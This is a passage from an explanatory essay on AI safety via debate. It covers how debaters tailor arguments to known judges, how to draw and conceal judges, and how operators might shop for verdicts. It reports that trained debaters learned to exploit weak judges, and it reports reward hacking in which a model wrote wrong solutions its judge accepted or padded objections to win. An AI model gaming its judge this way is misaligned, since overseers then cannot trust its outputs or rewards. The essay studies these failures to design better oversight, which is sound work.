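In the human part of the experiment, the debaters knew nothing about the people judging them, so it did not test disclosure, but it does show how judges with opposite beliefs respond to the same method. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half skeptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. All 68 judged consultancies, and 51 of them later judged debates. Each stage produced 448 usable sessions.

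People with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and skeptics were 4.7 points more accurate. The difference between these gains could be due to chance (p = 0.13). In debates, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The way the researchers chose judges for the debates makes the comparison with consultancy less reliable. They picked the 51 people who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best, and those people already had practice. Some of debate's advantage could therefore come from better judges. The paper's statistical models allow for differences between participants, but the raw gains of 15.2 and 4.7 points are not adjusted for them.

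Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which people hear a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

### Why both results can be right

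The two disclosure experiments measured different things, though their results seem to conflict. Carro and colleagues recorded which side a debater chose, while the COVID-19 researchers recorded whether the judge was right when the sides were fixed. A debater that has to defend a false claim can't switch to the true one when the judge would prefer it, so it can only change how it argues.

In the COVID-19 debates, both sides also got the same information about the judge. If one debater appeals to a skeptic's distrust of health officials, its opponent can anticipate the appeal and make a similar one, so their efforts may largely cancel out. Evidence also limits what tailoring can achieve, because a debater with the facts on its side can cite them whatever the judge believes. This limit is weaker on questions that no study or statistic settles, such as whether a teacher should overlook a struggling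 student's cheating.

Accuracy can also change little even when tailoring changes many verdicts. Suppose that in 100 debates, disclosure turns ten correct verdicts into wrong ones and eleven wrong verdicts into correct ones. Accuracy rises by only one percentage point, although disclosure has changed 21 verdicts. This could happen if tailoring made mainstream judges more likely to reach the correct verdict and skeptics less likely. On questions of value, no score would reflect such changes.

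The COVID-19 result is therefore reassuring mainly about factual debates with assigned sides. The side-switching experiment is more relevant to questions of value, even though its judge was imaginary. It shows that debaters respond to what they know about a judge, but we don't yet know how often this would change a real judge's verdict.

### How firmly people hold a mistaken belief

A debater gains more from knowing what a judge believes if the judge rarely changes their mind. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues also had 507 human judges across all its conditions. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the debaters did not know which ones. Among people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

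The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy was unimpressive. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Debate seems to have corrected many people's initial mistakes without making them reliable judges.

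Still, people changed their views more than most of the models with assigned beliefs did. Knowing a person's starting belief on one of these topics would therefore help a debater predict the final verdict less than knowing a model's assigned belief. But the topics were obscure ones, such as the history of supersonic aviation, that few people have strong feelings about. A judge's starting view would probably predict the verdict much better on abortion or immigration.

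Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges. Reading the debate raised the accuracy of people's group votes from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote was weighted by the person's stated confidence. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of groups of people, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

Among model judges, the makeup of the panel mattered more than its size. After discussing a debate, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1% accuracy, while seven judges drawn from a mix of models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of three identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the personas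 helped.

Given these results, a debater would benefit from knowing who is on the panel. If the judges are copies of one model with the same mistaken belief, persuading a majority may be enough, because the others tend to adopt the majority's view during discussion. Adding more copies does not fix this, since expanding the panels from three to seven judges did not reliably improve accuracy under any of the methods tested.

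### How much personal information helps an AI persuade people

No experiment seems to have told AI debaters about a real human judge, so the closest evidence comes from AI systems that try to persuade people one to one. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people had short debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of moving toward its position were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

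In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalization made much less difference. The most persuasive models relied on giving people a lot of information, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

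The larger experiment deserves more weight on the average effect of personalization, because Salvi and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4 with people, which is a less direct test of what the personal facts added. But personalization could still help a good deal on some of the hundreds of issues in that average. A debater that had read a hundred of a judge's past verdicts would also know far more about the judge than one given only a list of demographic facts.

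People did not hear two AI systems argue against each other in either experiment. An opponent might expose a tailored argument, as in the COVID-19 debates, or might just tailor its own argument too. This is a reason to be careful about applying either result to debate, especially the larger effect from the smaller experiment.

### Debaters trained on their judges

The debaters in both disclosure experiments were ordinary models following a prompt. Nobody had trained them to win debates, let alone before a particular judge. But debate is meant to be a training method, and if the same judge decides thousands of a debater's training debates, the debater can learn from the verdicts which arguments that judge rewards, even without a description of the judge.

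Carro and colleagues review newer work on training debaters in their 2026 paper. Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker model judge and found that accuracy on mathematical reasoning improved, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. So debate can make exploitation less common without eliminating it.

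Both training setups that Carro and colleagues describe relied on AI feedback. Apparently, no comparable experiment has trained debaters on the verdicts of known people. A direct test would train debaters on one group of human judges, then have them argue before the same group and before strangers with a similar mix of beliefs. If debaters defending false answers won more often before the judges they had trained on, the difference would measure what they had learned about those particular people. Running the test on value questions as well would show how often the debaters changed a verdict, though not whether the change was for the better.

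Human verdicts are expensive, so such a test might have to use a model trained to imitate each judge. Those imitations would be worth checking carefully first, because the personas in the COVID-19 experiment did no better than plain GPT-4o at matching people's verdicts after a debate.

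## Drawing and concealing the judges of an AI debate

Somebody has to choose the judges of an AI debate, even though nobody yet knows how well a trained debater could exploit them. No published protocol seems to cover the whole process, from deciding who is eligible to recording the verdict. The following procedure is a proposal inferred from court practice, research on peer review and the debate experiments. Researchers have already used some of its steps separately.

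1. The operator, meaning whoever runs the debate, fixes the list of eligible judges, gives it to an independent auditor and publishes how it chose them.
2. It sorts the judges into groups that tend to think alike and decides how many seats each group gets.
3. It caps the chance that any one judge gets the debate.
4. Once the question and the debaters' sides are final, software draws judges at random within each group, plus a few reserves in a fixed order. The operator commits to the result before the debate starts by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
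5. The debaters learn the judges' names after the verdict or not at all. The auditor can see them from the start.
6. Nobody redraws. If a judge drops out or has a conflict of interest, the next reserve from the same group takes over.
7. The operator logs every draw, replacement and vote, including those from debates it abandons.

The fingerprint has to cover a long secret number as well as the judges' names. A pool of 20 judges has only 1,140 possible panels of three, so without the number a debater could compute the fingerprint of every panel and find the one that matches.

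When appeals courts name judges late, the parties can still look for conflicts of interest. An AI debater doesn't need that protection, but the people affected by the verdict may. The operator could give them the names afterwards and try to keep the names out of anything the debaters read or train on, but that is hard to guarantee once the names are public. If the same judges will sit again, it is safer to keep the names private and have the auditor check for conflicts.

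### What knowing the judge is worth

Let w(a, j) be the probability that argument a wins before judge j, and let π(j) be the chance of drawing that judge. A debater who knows the judge can pick the best argument for each one. Its average chance of winning is

Σⱼ π(j) · maxₐ w(a, j)

A debater who doesn't know has to pick one argument for all of them, so the best it can do is

maxₐ Σⱼ π(j) · w(a, j)

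The second figure can never exceed the first. The difference between them is the advantage of knowing the judge, so it is also the most that concealment can remove.

Suppose there are two types of judge, A and B, and a debater can tailor its argument to either type or make a neutral argument.

| Argument | Wins before type A | Wins before type B | Wins before a hidden judge, pool 60% type A | Wins before a hidden judge, pool 80% type A |
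|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to A | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Tuned to B | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the 60% pool, a debater who knows the judge uses the matching argument and wins with probability 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.78. If the judge is hidden, the debater's best choice is the neutral argument, which wins with probability 0.60. Concealment therefore lowers the debater's chance of winning by 18 percentage points, and the judge hears an argument meant for the whole pool.

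In the 80% pool, a debater that knows the judge wins with probability 0.79, but the A-tuned argument still wins with probability 0.69 when the judge is hidden. Concealment therefore doesn't stop the debater from tailoring its argument to the typical judge. The pool doesn't have to be very lopsided for this to happen. With these numbers, the A-tuned argument does better than the neutral one once type A judges make up more than 63.6% of the pool, and the B-tuned argument does so once they make up less than 37.5%.

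These figures hold the opponent fixed. If the opponent also knows the judge, some of the advantage may cancel out, as it may have in the COVID-19 debates. Less of it would cancel out if one side's position suited the judge better.

Concealing the judges also doesn't protect against weaknesses that most judges share. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue over who committed the crime in detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common weakness in human judgment, by changing how the speeches used information from the opening, adding logical fallacies, adding professional jargon or making the speeches longer. They rewrote speeches for the side accusing the real culprit as often as for the side accusing an innocent suspect.

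Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself, so it isn't clear which worked. The debaters needed no information about their judges.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, and regenerated the rest. Without this screening, such tricks probably have a smaller average effect. But a debater could do its own screening by trying arguments on models until some work, then using those on people it knows nothing about.

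### Balancing the pool

An operator whose pool is 80% type A can toss a coin to choose the type and then draw a judge of that type, so that a hidden judge is equally likely to be either. The A-tuned argument then wins with probability 0.525, the B-tuned one with 0.55, and the neutral argument is again the best, with 0.60.

This gives a fifth of the judges half the say, which isn't obviously fair. On a factual question, the operator can test whether balancing makes verdicts more accurate. If the question is whether a city should ban cars from its centre, someone has to decide whose opinions the panel should reflect, and no method of drawing judges can settle that. The operator can at least decide before it knows how the judges would vote.

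A panel of two type A judges and one type B roughly matches a pool that is 60% type A, but it favors arguments tuned to type A. If a majority decides and the judges vote independently, the A-tuned argument wins 72% of the time and the neutral one 65%, so a debater who knows the panel's composition can gain an advantage without knowing who the judges are. The operator can fix this by drawing one judge of each type and tossing a coin to decide the type of the third. The neutral argument then does best, still winning 65% of the time, compared with 54% for the A-tuned argument and 58% for the B-tuned one.

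Models are harder to group than people, because models from different companies may make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) compares small language models as judges of whether an answer is correct. Of the ten possible juries of three drawn from five of the models, the best was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. An operator could group models by their mistakes on test questions, but this predicts only roughly which mistakes they will share on new questions.

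The danger is greatest if a debater deliberately looks for such mistakes. In a theoretical paper cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied juries might reduce the risk. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't fully test this, because the researchers assigned the statements to be argued, so debaters could not search for the claims their judges were worst at judging.

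Judges should also vote before they talk to each other. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs had to agree on a verdict in the same experiment, 54% of the judges in the minority switched sides, compared with 5% of those in the majority, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

### Capping each judge's chance

A purely random draw ignores how well a judge understands the question. Computer science conferences have the same difficulty when they assign papers to reviewers. They want each paper to go to people who know the subject, but some reviewers exaggerate their interest to help a friend's paper or hurt a rival's. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, address both concerns by maximizing the expected expertise of the reviewers while capping the probability that any given reviewer is assigned a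 given paper.

For debates, let s(i, j) score how well judge j's expertise matches debate i, and let p(i, j) be the chance that this judge gets that debate. The program chooses the probabilities that

maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j) · p(i, j)

subject to three limits:

- The probabilities for each debate add up to the number of judges it needs.
- The probabilities for each judge add up to no more than that judge's maximum workload.
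- No single p(i, j) exceeds the cap q.

Suppose there are two debates, one about vaccines and one about taxes. Each needs one judge, and each of four judges can take at most one debate. Their match scores are:

| Judge | Vaccine debate | Tax debate |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| X | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Lowering the cap gives the following results:

| Cap | Judge of the vaccine debate | Judge of the tax debate | Expected total match |
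|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | W | 1.60 |
| 50% | W or X, 50% each | W or Y, 50% each | 1.55 |
| 40% | W 40%, X 40%, Y 20% | W 40%, Y 40%, Z 20% | 1.44 |
| 25% | Any of the four, 25% each | Any of the four, 25% each | 1.20 |

Capping each judge's chance of being chosen at 50% lowers the quality of the match by only 3% from the best possible, because each debate has two fairly good judges. A 25% cap lowers it by 25%, because it brings in people who know little about the subject. A lower cap is impossible with four judges, since their chances would add up to less than 100%.

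The program produces only probabilities, so the operator still has to draw the judges. Drawing separately for each debate won't work, because under the 50% cap W could be picked for both. Jecmen and colleagues instead shift probability around a loop. If W's chance of the vaccine debate rises to 100%, X's must fall to zero, and Y gets the tax debate because W can no longer take it. Shifting the same amount the other way gives the vaccine debate to X and the tax debate to W. A coin toss between these two assignments gives every judge the right chance of each debate. In larger cases the algorithm repeats this step until every seat has a judge, weighting each toss so that the probabilities stay correct on average.

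They tested the method on data reconstructed from a 2018 conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. When they capped each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50%, the assignments kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality. They also simulated a reviewer who lied about their interests to get a particular paper. Under the usual method, a reviewer who ranked eighth for the paper by expertise could guarantee getting it, and one who ranked hundredth had a better than 25% chance. The cap limited the chance of success to 50%.

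A human judge with strong views on abortion might exaggerate their expertise for the same reason, and an operator might inflate the score of a judge it likes. The cap limits how much either can gain from one debate, and nobody has to prove a motive. It also means that even a debater who has seen all the scores can't be sure who the judge is.

The lowest possible cap depends on the size of the pool. One small conference in the tests had 24 reviewers and needed three for each paper. A 10% cap was impossible there because 24 × 10% is only 2.4. With the 25% cap proposed in Congress, a panel of three would need a pool of at least twelve judges.

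The method can also keep two members of the same group, such as two people from one employer, off the same panel. In the large conference, with reviewers in random groups of 15, this rule reduced the match no further than the 50% cap alone did. With only three huge groups, the method still kept 99.1% of the match. Handling arbitrary rules about which pairs may sit together is much harder. Jecmen and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it is unlikely to exist.

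AAAI, a large AI conference, has used capped assignment several times. According to Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, a cap alone can leave assignments more predictable than they need to be. If three reviewers are equally good for each of three papers, a 50% cap may still give each paper only two possible reviewers. Giving each reviewer a one-in-three chance of getting each paper would produce equally good matches and be harder to predict. Their solution replaces p, a reviewer's chance of getting a paper, with a curve such as p − βp² in the objective, where β is between 0 and 1. Each further increase in a reviewer's chance then adds less to the objective, so the program spreads the chances out when doing so lowers match quality only slightly.

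Spreading them out also helps later checks. Suppose a debater uses the A-tuned argument in 100 debates before the 60% pool and wins 48 of 60 before type A judges and 10 of 40 before type B judges, for an overall win rate of 58%. Weighting the two types equally gives (80% + 25%) / 2, or 52.5%, which estimates its win rate with a balanced pool. This works only if every type had some chance of being drawn, so the log should include the draw probabilities as well as the judges' names.

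### Sharing debates evenly among the judges

In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) of the University of Michigan used a simpler method for assigning judges to debates. Students argued about political issues over an anonymous chat, and half of them pretended to hold the opposite view. Other students from the same session read the logs and decided who argued best and who was pretending.

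For each debate in turn, the algorithm excludes the two debaters and draws three judges from everyone else, giving more weight to people who have judged fewer debates so far. A session of 15 people could hold seven debates, which need 21 verdicts. If everyone judges, nine people judge once and six judge twice. In the first debate, each of the 13 possible judges has a 3/13 (23%) chance of being drawn.

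Keeping workloads even makes later draws easier to predict. After four debates, 12 of the 15 people have judged once. If the other three aren't in the fifth debate, they are very likely to judge it. This did no harm in Michigan, because the students judged after they had finished debating. If debaters might know who has already judged, an operator could draw the judges for the whole series before the first debate, as the capped method does.

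The rule against judging one's own debate would also need to change for AI. The closest equivalent is to exclude copies of the debating model, and probably other models trained on its outputs. Gamba and colleagues paid judges partly for agreeing with the majority about the best argument. This feature is better left out, because on a question of value it would reward judges for guessing what the rest of the pool believes.

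### Judges who give themselves away

A debater may work out what a judge believes without learning the judge's name. The judges at New York University showed the debaters their probabilities and could also write up to 750 characters in each round to ask questions or explain how the case looked so far. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, so some could probably recognize each other's writing. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues kept the judge from using that as a clue by showing neither speech until both were finished.

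Suppose a judge's questions let a debater guess the judge's type correctly 80% of the time, whichever type it is. In the 60% pool, a debater who tailors the argument to the guess wins 78% of the time when the guess is right and 31% when it is wrong, or 68.6% overall. The debater therefore recovers almost half of the advantage lost when the judge's type was concealed.

The simplest answer is to have judges read a finished debate, as people did in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues. But then the judges can't ask about whatever confuses them, and the verdict might depend on that point.

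A compromise would be to let one person ask questions during the debate and have others vote on the transcript. The debaters would learn much about the questioner but very little about the voters. The questioner might not ask what the voters want to know, but several voters could send in questions beforehand for the questioner to combine and reword. No one seems to have tested this arrangement.

### Random judges and expertise

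A lottery can pick a judge who doesn't understand the subject. This matters less in debate than in most methods, since the judges at New York University usually reached the right answer without having read the stories the debates were about.

That result depended on capable debaters who had access to the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied model judges on tasks such as code and logic, and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 14 of 20 combinations of models and methods, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. If inexpert judges tend to make the same kind of mistake, adding more of them won't average it out.

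An operator can require judges to pass a test on the subject, then draw at random from those who pass. But the test may change the mix of opinions in the pool. Transport engineers, for example, might understand a ban on cars better than other people and also be unusually likely to support or oppose it. The operator should therefore measure the leanings of the judges who pass as well as those of the applicants. For value questions, a test of whether judges can follow the arguments seems more appropriate than a professional qualification.

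### Different verdicts in identical debates

When judges are assigned at random, two identical debates can end differently. Suppose that after hearing a debate, 60% of the pool would support a car ban and 40% would oppose it. With one random judge each, two copies of the debate would get opposite verdicts 48% of the time. Panels of three would reduce this only to 46%, and panels of 15 to 34%.

A single permanent judge would give consistent verdicts if that judge's view were steady, but nobody would see the disagreement among the other possible judges. With a panel, the operator can publish the vote. A reader who sees that a ban won by nine votes to six knows that another panel could easily have gone the other way.

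Sometimes consistency matters more, for example when several debates concern parts of the same policy. The operator could then assign the whole set to one randomly drawn panel. It would have to define the set before the draw. Otherwise it could add a debate later because it liked the panel, much as the Alabama lawyers tried to use a related-case rule to reach Judge Thompson. The debaters would also learn about the panel as the set went on, so a long set would gradually undo the concealment.

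### Operators who shop for judges

An operator has easier ways to get a friendly judge than a plaintiff does. If each run of a debate has a 40% chance of producing the verdict the operator wants, five runs with fresh judges have a 92% chance of producing it at least once. The operator could publish the favorable run and truthfully say that it drew the judges at random. It could also choose the pool. Raising the share of type A judges from 60% to 80% would increase the A-tuned argument's chance of success from 58% to 69%, and every draw would still pass an audit.

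The operator can also choose which verdicts to count after the debate. Carro and colleagues found that people's accuracy after a debate rose from 61.3% to 75% when they kept only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up 27.6% of the total. Such a filter is useful on factual questions if the operator sets the threshold beforehand. On abortion or immigration, it would mostly keep the judges who are least willing to change their minds, and an operator who tried several thresholds could probably find one that gave the result it wanted.

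Psychologists and medical researchers limit this kind of selection by registering a study before they run it. Liu and colleagues did so for the detective debates. They assigned people to debates on a schedule fixed beforehand, and reported excluding 31 of 400 participants for failing a check on the story or reading too fast. An operator could register the question, the pool of judges, the number of debates and the rule for combining votes. An operator that wanted five runs would register all five and count every vote.

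Registration works better with human judges than with models. If an outside body recruits and pays the judges, the operator can't call on them again without leaving a record. But anyone can rerun a model judge privately for little money, find out how it usually votes, and register the debate only if the odds look good. Drawing the judge after registration, using a public source of random numbers, makes the final result harder to predict but doesn't stop the operator from estimating the odds. A company could commit in advance to hold a debate on every decision of a certain kind, so that an unfavorable debate it never registered would show up as a gap in the register.

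Random seeds need the same care. Carro and colleagues used each debate's identifier as the seed for ordering the judges on their panels, so that anyone could reproduce the order. This is good practice for an experiment, but an operator with a stake in the result could try several identifiers until one gave a convenient order. Such an operator should get the identifier from the outside registry.

### Training debaters and deciding a single question

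Hiding the judge's name does much less when the debates are used for training, because the debater learns from the verdicts which arguments win on average. In the example, training would push the debater toward the neutral argument with the 60% pool and toward the A-tuned argument with the 80% pool.

A judge's identity cannot be concealed if the same model judges every training debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker one as the judge. The judge never changed during training. In one version the stronger model only wrote solutions, and in the other it also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong.

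The model working alone soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the model alone, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and the last. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of debate compensated for this.

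The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the average of the votes. Averaging makes the reward less noisy, but it does not replace a varied pool of judges, because all eight votes come from one model and share its blind spots.

Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the players to keep the debates honest. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but made the debates somewhat less clear. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless someone adds such limits. They could tell the limits worked because they had the correct answers. But on a question of value, an operator who adjusts the rules until the verdicts look sensible is relying on its own opinion.

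The safeguards therefore matter to different degrees in the two settings. In training, a second run of a debate is harmless if both verdicts count toward the reward. The main concerns are who is in the pool of judges and how long they stay in it. Replacing some judges regularly would give the debater less time to learn their habits. When a single debate informs a decision, somebody acts on one verdict, so a hidden rerun can change the outcome. Concealing the judge can still stop a debater from tailoring its argument to that person.

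An operator that uses judges both to train debaters and to decide real questions should keep a separate pool for each. If a debater learned the A-tuned argument from a training pool with 80% type A judges, the argument would win 69% of the time when the same pool decided a real question. It would win 58% of the time before a separate pool with 60% type A judges, slightly less than the neutral argument. Separation helps less if both pools have the same leanings, and it would not have protected the people in the detective experiment from tricks that work on most readers.
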